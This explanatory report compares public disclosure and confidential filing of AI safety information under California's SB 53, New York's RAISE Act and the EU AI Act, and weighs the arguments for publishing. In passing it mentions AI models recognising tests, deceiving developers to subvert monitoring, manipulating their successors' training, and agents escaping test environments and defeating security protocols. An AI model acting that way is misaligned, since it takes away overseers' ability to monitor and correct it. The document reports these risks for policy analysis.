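# Public disclosure and confidential reporting of AI safety information

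## What AI developers know about risk and whom they can tell

Several governments now require AI companies to report safety information, and each must decide who can read it. Under public disclosure, a company publishes the information, usually on its own website. Under confidential filing, it gives the information to a state agency that must, or may, keep it from the public. California uses both in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

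These laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Well-known examples include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### What the developer knows

Anyone can probe a released model for weaknesses, but it is much harder to find out how the company built it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know which data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this is never made public. Researchers cannot get the missing information by building their own copy, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The strongest systems are also not always released.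 In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appears to be more powerful than its top model Mythos and that it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Most of the information a safety law could require from an AI developer concerns its capability tests, assessments of catastrophic risk, security measures, incidents, or use of its own models.

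Capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues warn that test results do not reliably predict how models behave in real use, and that models now more often recognise when they are being tested. An outsider who sees only the score therefore learns little, and will want to know how the company arrived at it.

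A company's assessment of catastrophic risk is a judgement based on test results, its safeguards, and its guesses about who might misuse the model or how the model might misbehave. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (an AI system pursuing ends its makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers need to see the reasoning behind the estimate to judge whether "low" is right.

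Security measures mainly protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, noted that outsiders could not tell whether leading developers had adopted several recommended protections, including access controls and systems for detecting insider threats.

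Developers may also have records of safety incidents. California requires them to report a class of serious events it calls critical safety incidents, but a company's records can include much more, such as safeguards that failed without any known harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on Anthropic's chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Testing the public product would not have revealed this gap, which the public learned of because Anthropic disclosed it in a report.

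Companies also miss incidents, and a duty to report covers only what the developer has noticed, whoever receives the report. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest of its 2026 testing incidents went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

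The last kind, internal use, is a developer's own use of a model, including before or without public release. Outsiders see less of it than of the other kinds. It may still matter a great deal, because a model used inside an AI company can affect the next model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, names the possibility that such a model could manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence used to judge their safety. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has sections on how the company monitors its staff's use of Claude for coding and on the security of its model weights, as well as an appendix whose title and contents the company blacked out.

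### Who can receive it

The widest audience for safety information is the public. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often prioritize this audience, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify a technology's harms, especially when government resources are limited.

A single agency is a much smaller audience than the public but has more power to act. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports. An agency can order its staff to read a filing, compare it with last year's and ask the company questions, while no one can order a newspaper to do these things.

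A filing may also reach several parts of government, either because the developer sends it to more than one or because the agency that received it passes it to other offices, which is called onward sharing. California allows incident reports to be passed to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate" state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests choosing recipients by subject, with a cybersecurity agency for cyber matters and a biosecurity agency for biological ones.

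Finally, a company can share safety information with an independent body. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had a version that included five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then published its conclusions. Such a body is a custodian that holds sensitive information and decides who may see it, though the company usually keeps some control over what the reviewer may disclose. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers from disclosing confidential information but otherwise leaves them free to publish criticism, including of the company's conduct.

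A law can combine all of these approaches. Kolt and colleagues would send details of how a company trains its models to government alone. Risk assessments, incidents and safeguards would go to government, independent experts and other developers, provided those developers report too. They would let a developer show evidence of dangerous capabilities to some government bodies but not others. California makes some documents public and keeps others on file with the state. The choice between public and confidential should therefore be judged separately for each piece of information, since a law may get it wrong for one and right for another.

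### Why anyone would hold something back

Two common reasons for secrecy are to protect trade secrets and to avoid information hazards. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect, such as a recipe for mixing training data. Publishing it harms the owner, because competitors can then copy it. An information hazard is the risk that true information causes harm when it spreads, for example by helping someone build a weapon. The people harmed may have no connection to the company, so although a company can choose to give up its own trade secrets, its consent doesn't make hazardous information safe to publish.

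Developers redact documents, removing passages before publication, to protect trade secrets, to withhold hazardous information, and for other reasons. Anthropic's policy allows redaction for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it acknowledges that the justification will often be "very high-level". When it published a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it explained that the internal version contained proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses still subject to refinement. Unfinished analysis is neither a trade secret nor an information hazard in the ordinary sense, and readers cannot tell which of the three kinds of material a given redaction removed.

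Many governments let citizens request copies of official documents, so a journalist could ask an agency for a report that a company filed confidentially. Confidential filings also need a public-records exemption, a rule that allows or requires the agency to refuse these requests. California has such an exemption for incident reports.

### One test, four audiences

A developer that wants to know whether its model gives real help with a biological weapon usually runs an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Having volunteers grow a real pathogen would be dangerous, and a study that came too close to real weapons work could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers therefore often use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.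 If the group with the model does far better, the developer may conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold. In Anthropic's version of such a threshold, the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

The result has four parts, the simplest of which is that the model crossed the threshold. This fact contains no instructions, and companies already publish facts like it. In July 2026, Anthropic stated that it treats Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1 capabilities", its label for help with known weapons. The public can then ask what safeguards the model has, while malicious readers learn only which model might be worth trying to trick.

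The score measures how much the model helped. An overall score lets outsiders compare models and see whether the company's conclusion was a close call. A breakdown by stage is more sensitive, because it would show an attacker where the model is most useful and where they would still need a human expert.

A description of the test method covers who took part, how long they had, which tools the model could use and whether its safeguards were on. The score is hard to interpret without these details. Bengio and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies, most of which found little or no effect, had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants. An outline of the method reveals nothing dangerous, but a full account of how testers got the most help from the model is partly a guide to doing the same. Kolt and colleagues say that government, other developers and independent experts should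 receive information including evaluation methods, the size and skills of the test team and the details of how testers adapted the model.

That leaves the exact questions the testers asked the model, and its answers. If the model can help someone build a weapon, its answers contain some of the instructions. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because later models might train on them and score well from memory.

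A cautious developer could therefore publish the fact, the overall score and an outline of the method on its website. It could give all four pieces to a single agency. If the agency had scientists qualified to assess the prompts and computers secure enough to store the file, it could check whether the prompts were hard enough to justify the conclusion. Passing the file to public health, police and defence offices would help more officials prepare for an attack, but it would also create more copies to steal or misuse. An independent laboratory could rerun the prompts and report publicly whether the score holds up, without publishing any of the questions. The public would then have some reason beyond the company's word to believe a finding it cannot check.

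Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, but should first give specific details of a concrete vulnerability to those who can fix it. By that rule, developers can publish the threshold finding but should share the prompts with very few people. The rule doesn't settle how widely to share the score and the method, which fall in between, and current practice varies. Bengio and colleagues found that developers report chemical and biological results in varying detail or withhold them entirely.

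### Disclosure without a licence

The effect of a transparency law depends largely on who receives the information, because the developer still decides whether to release the model. Under a licensing system, such as the one for new medicines, a company must satisfy a regulator before it sells the product, so the public can get some protection even if it sees little of what the company submitted. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. A developer that reports an alarming test result has met its disclosure duty and can still release the model. Any pressure to decide differently has to come from people who have read the result: customers who go elsewhere, researchers who find a mistake, officials who open an inquiry under another law, or legislators who write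 a new one. Kolt and colleagues expect that a duty to report test results could by itself deter companies from speeding ahead at the expense of safety. It may, but only if the company cares what those readers think.

There are three competing views on whom AI developers should tell about risk. The first is that safety information should be public unless there is a specific reason to withhold it, so that people can check both the companies and the officials who oversee them. The second is that government should receive the sensitive details in confidence, because officials can act on facts that would be dangerous or ruinous to publish, and companies may be franker if their reports stay private. The third is that somebody outside government must also have the information, because an agency with exclusive knowledge of the most powerful AI systems could use it as leverage over companies, pass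 it on secretly, or grow too close to the firms it oversees.

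## How current laws divide public from confidential information

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each model they release. They must also send the state confidential reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. Most of these duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

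Nearly every duty depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Even a huge cyberattack would therefore usually fall outside the definition if a human directed it with a model's help.

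### What California developers publish

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. It must cover, among other things, the capability thresholds the company treats as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to incidents and the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

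California's SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety that a developer's framework must reach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis for an 11 September hearing, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. A vague framework therefore carries less legal risk for the company than a precise one, and readers can object only if they notice the vagueness.

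Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to provide only basic information, such as a website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A company can put all of this in the "system card" that many developers already publish with a model.

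SB 53 lets a company redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law doesn't expressly let any agency demand that text. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies.

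California law lets developers keep some safety information from both the public and the state. In the weapons test example from the previous section, a large developer that releases the model must publish a summary of the assessment and its result, but it doesn't have to send the state the detailed scores, method or prompts, even in confidence. For released models, California officials therefore get roughly the same information as the public, unless the company volunteers more or something goes wrong.

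### What they file in confidence

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
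- the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Deception by a model is the only incident that can require a report before it causes injury or damage. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it led to an injury. Deception must also be serious enough to count, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

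The developer has 15 days to report an incident from the day it discovers it, so a company that takes three months to notice a failure, as Anthropic did with one of its 2026 testing incidents, could still report it on time. The report must include the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may file an amended report when it learns more.

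If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The committee gave the example of a company detecting that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon, and said the company would still have to report to OES within 15 days. Members of the public can also report incidents to OES, but the office only has to review developers' reports.

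The other confidential filing concerns internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to OES, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models. For a powerful model that the company never releases, such as Anthropic's "Model 2", this summary may be the state's only regular account, because a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes a model available to others. The public can read Anthropic's general framework for managing internal use, but SB 53 gives it no right to see what the company concluded about Model 2.

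### Who can read the filings

SB 53's public-records exemption covers incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports of danger. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such limits on public access. The Legislature found that the documents may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". It did not cite trade secrets in that finding, though the law protects them in several other clauses.

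The exemption lets OES refuse a request, but it doesn't by itself forbid the office to release a report. The rule for reports related to internal use is stricter, and OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 requires officials to strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security before they pass incident reports to other parts of government. It doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own report.

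A 24-hour warning is less certain to stay confidential. The exemption covers incident reports submitted to OES, but the warning may go to a police force or another agency. Other exemptions, such as those for police investigations, would determine whether a journalist could obtain it.

Starting on 1 January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The committee expected these summaries to be public and not to identify the company. There are so few frontier developers that explaining what went wrong could easily identify the company, so it may be hard to publish much more than a count of incidents.

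The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies to large developers that fail to publish or file a required document, fail to report an incident, break their own framework, or make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

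Outsiders can help enforce the publication duties, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework and compare it with what the company later does. They can't detect a missing incident report unless the incident becomes known some other way.

### How the line moved in 2025

The version of SB 53 that the same committee analysed on 16 July 2025 sent incident reports to the Attorney General. It also required large developers to publish, on their own websites, any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. By September, the bill sent incident reports to OES instead and required a confidential summary in place of the published assessment. Developers therefore had to disclose less detail about internal-use risks, and to fewer readers.

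The committee's September analysis lists the internal-use change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the Legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. The July text already let companies redact trade secrets from the published assessments, so trade secrets alone can't explain a change that keeps the rest of those assessments from the public too.

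Moving the reports to OES separated the office that receives them from the office that can sue. That may make a company less nervous about reporting, but the lawyers who enforce the law may depend on an emergency agency to notice a problem and tell them.

The definition of an incident also narrowed. In July, it covered any unauthorised access to model weights, even if no one was hurt, loss of control that damaged only property, and deception of the developer without proof of materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition of a catastrophe widened, however, as the threshold fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

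The final law also requires less detail in public documents. The July bill would have made developers publish the results of outside assessments, how much access the assessors had before release, and any limits the company placed on what assessors could tell the public or officials. If a release posed a catastrophic risk, the company would also have had to publish its reasons for going ahead. The final law requires developers to publish summaries and the extent of outsiders' involvement. The Legislature also dropped annual independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

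### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it aligns some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The main difference is New York's shorter deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours. Developers send the reports to the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new office there will administer the Act and enforce some of it, so New York, unlike California, sends incident reports to an agency that helps enforce the law.

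MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final RAISE Act drops the original proposal's third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowers its fines, but keeps the 72-hour rule. The Illinois counterpart to these laws is SB 315.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Article 55 requires the developers of such models to assess and reduce that risk, and to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out specific steps for meeting these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

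Signatories to the Code give the AI Office their full safety framework within five business days of adopting it, and normally a full report on each model by the time they put it on the European market. Both are unredacted except where national security law requires redaction. Signatories promise to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them. European officials can therefore read the reasoning behind a company's risk estimates, while Californian officials have only the published summary. However, Californian citizens have a firmer legal right to a published summary than the Code gives Europeans.

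| | Published | Filed with government | Deadline for incident reports | Who may see the filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers' frameworks; a transparency report for each released model | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | OES, and other parts of government that receive incident reports from it; exempt from public-records requests |
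| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers' safety frameworks; transparency reports | Critical safety incidents; disclosure statements from large developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Department of Financial Services, which publishes annual reports from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of training data; summarised frameworks and model reports where necessary | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, under a duty of confidentiality |

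The table's entries on New York's 24-hour limit, disclosure statements and annual reports have the weakest sourcing, because they come from *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a Wikipedia article copied onto Kris Yotam's wiki.

Under the European Code, the reporting deadline depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of model weights counts as a breach even if no one is hurt, so the theft that California's definition misses would be reportable in Europe within five days. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

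Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that they obtain. Citizens can still request Commission documents under the EU's general access law, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. California's exemption for incident reports has no public-interest test. The maximum fines also differ greatly. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

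### The federal scheme that lapsed

The United States briefly had a national rule that used only confidential filing. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. Companies had to report their training activities, how they protected their model weights, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence and restricts publication of what companies submit in confidence.

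In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies training such a model, or planning to within six months, would have notified the bureau and then answered its questions within 30 days. The bureau would not have published the answers. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule.

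The lapsed scheme went further than SB 53 in one respect, because officials would have learned about a powerful model while the company was still training it and could have asked follow-up questions. But it depended on a single president's order, and because it left no public documents, outsiders had little information to use once it ended.

A future federal scheme could also displace part of California's. SB 53 allows OES to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's, even if that standard doesn't require companies to report to the state. California could then stop receiving reports.

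### What California may change next

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security protocols. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), and Newsom released the agency's report on 18 November.

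The report recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and expanding the reporting of incidents to government agencies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Reports filed that soon will often be incomplete, but SB 53 already lets companies amend them. The shorter deadline would not apply to events outside the four kinds. The Governor's office referred to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Most of these probably caused no death or injury, so a developer would have to report them only if they involved catastrophic damage or the kind of deception the law covers. Widening the definition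 of a critical safety incident would therefore give the state more information than shortening the deadline.

Neither change would by itself make incident reports public. Jefferson Public Radio describes wider sharing of reports with government agencies but doesn't mention publishing them. Unless the Legislature also amends the public-records exemption, reports will stay closed to the public whether they are filed in 48 hours or 15 days. Singer and colleagues, writing eight days before the Governor's announcement, also wanted California to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

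The public might learn more about companies' internal use of AI. The November report would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. From that figure, readers would learn something about a company's internal work without learning how its models are built, though it is unclear whether the company would have to give it to everyone or only to the state. Other proposals would require independent testing by licensed auditors and let the state order an emergency shutdown.

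The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, is leaving for the US Congress and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

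## The case for publishing

Supporters of public disclosure want companies to publish by default and give a reason for anything they withhold. At present, outsiders usually have to justify disclosure instead. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, evaluators such as METR must justify in advance each piece of information they want to make public. Most supporters would exempt some information from publication, but they disagree about what.

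### What supporters would publish

In October 2024, weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who disagreed about the bill, published a joint proposal in TIME. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, and Ball was a policy analyst. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they called for three kinds of disclosure and for legal protection for whistleblowers. The California Report followed in June 2025, and in July Anthropic published a two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which it defended in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025).

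| | Companies would publish | Companies could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Ball | The fact that a model in development has reached a major new capability; the goals and principles they train models to follow; safety cases (arguments for why a model won't cause a catastrophe) | How they achieved the capability; sensitive intellectual property in safety cases |
| Bommasani and colleagues | How they get training data; safety practices; security practices; tests before release; how people use the models | Details of specific vulnerabilities, until those who can fix them have had notice; sensitive commercial information, which could go to government; incident reports that contain proprietary information |
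| Anthropic | Their framework for managing catastrophic risk; a summary of tests, results and safeguards for each new model; a statement that they follow their framework | Trade secrets; confidential business information; anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security |

Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal goes furthest in disclosing a company's internal work, because the public would learn about a dangerous capability before the model was for sale. The nearest equivalent under SB 53 is the confidential summary that large developers send to OES. Kokotajlo and Ball also suggested that a federal agency could announce the capability without naming the company. But each company's own safety plan would define what counts as a major capability, so a company with a vague plan would have little to announce.

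Anthropic's proposal is closer to SB 53, the law California passed two months later, but its exemption for "confidential business information" is wider than the law's exemption for trade secrets. A company could use the exemption for almost anything it would rather keep private, although it would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction. The proposal would not require companies to report incidents, publicly or in confidence. None of the three proposals would make companies publish their incident reports.

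### Why tell everyone

Nobody knows in advance who will spot an error. An agency can hire experts in the risks it expects, but a flaw in a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might be obvious only to someone who has spent years growing the organism. Bommasani and colleagues point out that thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI models, far more than any company employs, and that they have more varied backgrounds and no commercial ties to the developer. Kokotajlo and Ball expect the same benefit from publishing the principles a company trains its model to follow. Users could then tell whether an odd behaviour was intended, and researchers could collect the cases that weren't. Outsiders can find mistakes only in what is published, and a one-paragraph summary of a test gives them very little to check.

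Publication also doesn't require anyone to trust an agency. A confidential filing protects the public only if officials have the time to read it, the expertise to understand it and the will to act. Governments also change their minds, and when the federal reporting scheme lapsed, it left the public no published record to rely on, whereas readers can copy and keep what a company has published. The weakness of this argument is that someone competent still has to read the material, usually without being paid by the state.

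A published document reaches other countries, rival developers and future victims at the same time. The recipients of incident reports named by SB 53 are all American, so a European health ministry would have no right to see one. Rival developers need the information because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, as Bommasani and colleagues note. They would warn the affected companies first, giving them time to fix the weakness before the details spread. Publication also helps people who are later harmed, since a published risk assessment is evidence of what the company knew before it released the model.

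False statements are easier to catch when they are public. If a company's website claims that it tested a model for a week with its safeguards off, the engineers who ran the test can read the claim and know whether it is true, but they may never see what the company's lawyers sent to an agency. California also penalises false statements in confidential filings, but few of the people who could recognise one will read it. Anthropic wants it to be illegal for a company to lie about whether it follows its framework, partly because existing whistleblower laws would then protect employees who expose the lie. Under Anthropic's proposal, an attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, though the company would have 30 days to correct them.

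Finally, when information is public, officials can't use exclusive knowledge of it to gain an advantage over a company, a rival politician or the public. Kokotajlo and Ball worry that only AI companies and perhaps the "upper echelon" of the American government will know about highly capable future systems, a situation they call "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government".

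Their deeper argument is about democracy, and it would hold even if no reader found a mistake. The leading companies say that AI policy should be set democratically, but voters can't deliberate about systems they don't know exist. This is a good reason to publish what models can do and the goals companies train them to pursue, but a much weaker reason to publish how a company guards its servers, because voters can leave that to specialists without losing control of policy.

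### What companies publish by choice

Anthropic also argued for writing disclosure into law because companies could otherwise withdraw it as their models become more powerful. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the best-known measure of whether this is happening. It asks 100 yes-or-no questions about what each of 13 companies discloses about itself and its flagship model, and gives one point for each adequate disclosure. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the companies could then challenge the result. Anthropic, for example, got the point for explaining how it acquires training data because its report on Claude 4 lists the kinds of sources it uses (Stanford CRFM, *Anthropic Transparency Report*).

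The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest of any year, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The December 2025 edition is the latest on the index's website, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites the decline.

The drop from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates how much companies have stopped disclosing. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same between the two editions, and the researchers made several harder. For instance, a description as broad as "text generation" no longer earns a point. In 2024 all 14 companies in the index submitted reports, often with information they had never published before. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers searched public sources for information on the other six, including Anthropic.

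Some of the decline is real, though. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports in both years and all lost points, from two for Amazon to 29 for Meta, although harder questions may account for some of that. The number of companies willing to submit a report also fell, and that number doesn't depend on the scoring.

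Much of the index covers topics such as training data and energy use, so the safety scores are more relevant here. The average score on questions about risk fell from 47% in 2024 (Bommasani and colleagues) to 32% in 2025, while the average for safeguards rose from 31% to 37%. Because the questions changed, these figures show only that safety disclosure didn't clearly improve. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published results of tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch.

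Companies became more open about how they protect their model weights. An earlier study had found that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration that they would secure their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index had described their protections, some at the researchers' request. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

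A second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the quality of twelve developers' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

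The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers also scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. But they found that some companies had weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without a clear justification. SB 53 should help, because it requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change. Both studies cover the period before the law took effect, so they show how little companies disclose voluntarily, but not how much more they disclose under a legal duty.

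### Lawyers and public documents

The main objection to publication is that a company's lawyers will remove anything from a public document that could be used against the company. The public would then get a bland text, and the company might even avoid writing down its real doubts.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell the model, and are slower to publish risk results because these could lead to lawsuits. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' safety frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. No company scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. California's SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them another reason to be vague.

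One reply is that lawyers also read what a company sends to an agency, at least if the agency can investigate the company or pass the filing to someone who can. Another is that companies facing similar legal risks publish very different amounts. If one company's lawyers can approve a detailed commitment, other companies' lawyers probably can too. Stelling and colleagues' figure of 54% shows how much the industry has approved so far. IBM's score of 95 is less persuasive, because its customers are businesses that want assurances about what they buy, and it put the cost of building the model at about $10 million, far below the cost of a state-of-the-art model. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a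 high one.

Legislators can also ask for specific facts, such as the number of testers, how many days they had with the model, and whether its safeguards were on. These are harder for a company to soften than a description of its "appropriate safeguards". Bommasani and colleagues add that American courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than one to disclose highly subjective views, so a law that requires facts is also safer from a First Amendment challenge.

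However, facts alone leave out the reasoning behind a judgement such as Anthropic's "low" estimate of misalignment risk, and that reasoning is the part a company with doubts about a model is most likely to cut from a public document. The objection is therefore a weak argument against publishing test results and methods, but a much stronger one against relying on published documents for a company's frank view of an uncertain risk.

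Other critics accept publication but doubt that it achieves much without further powers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a company could comply with SB 53 by announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it doesn't think the risk is important. A company could also drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. The law would not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk that it discovered in a model already on sale. Since no one checks compliance systematically, the group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

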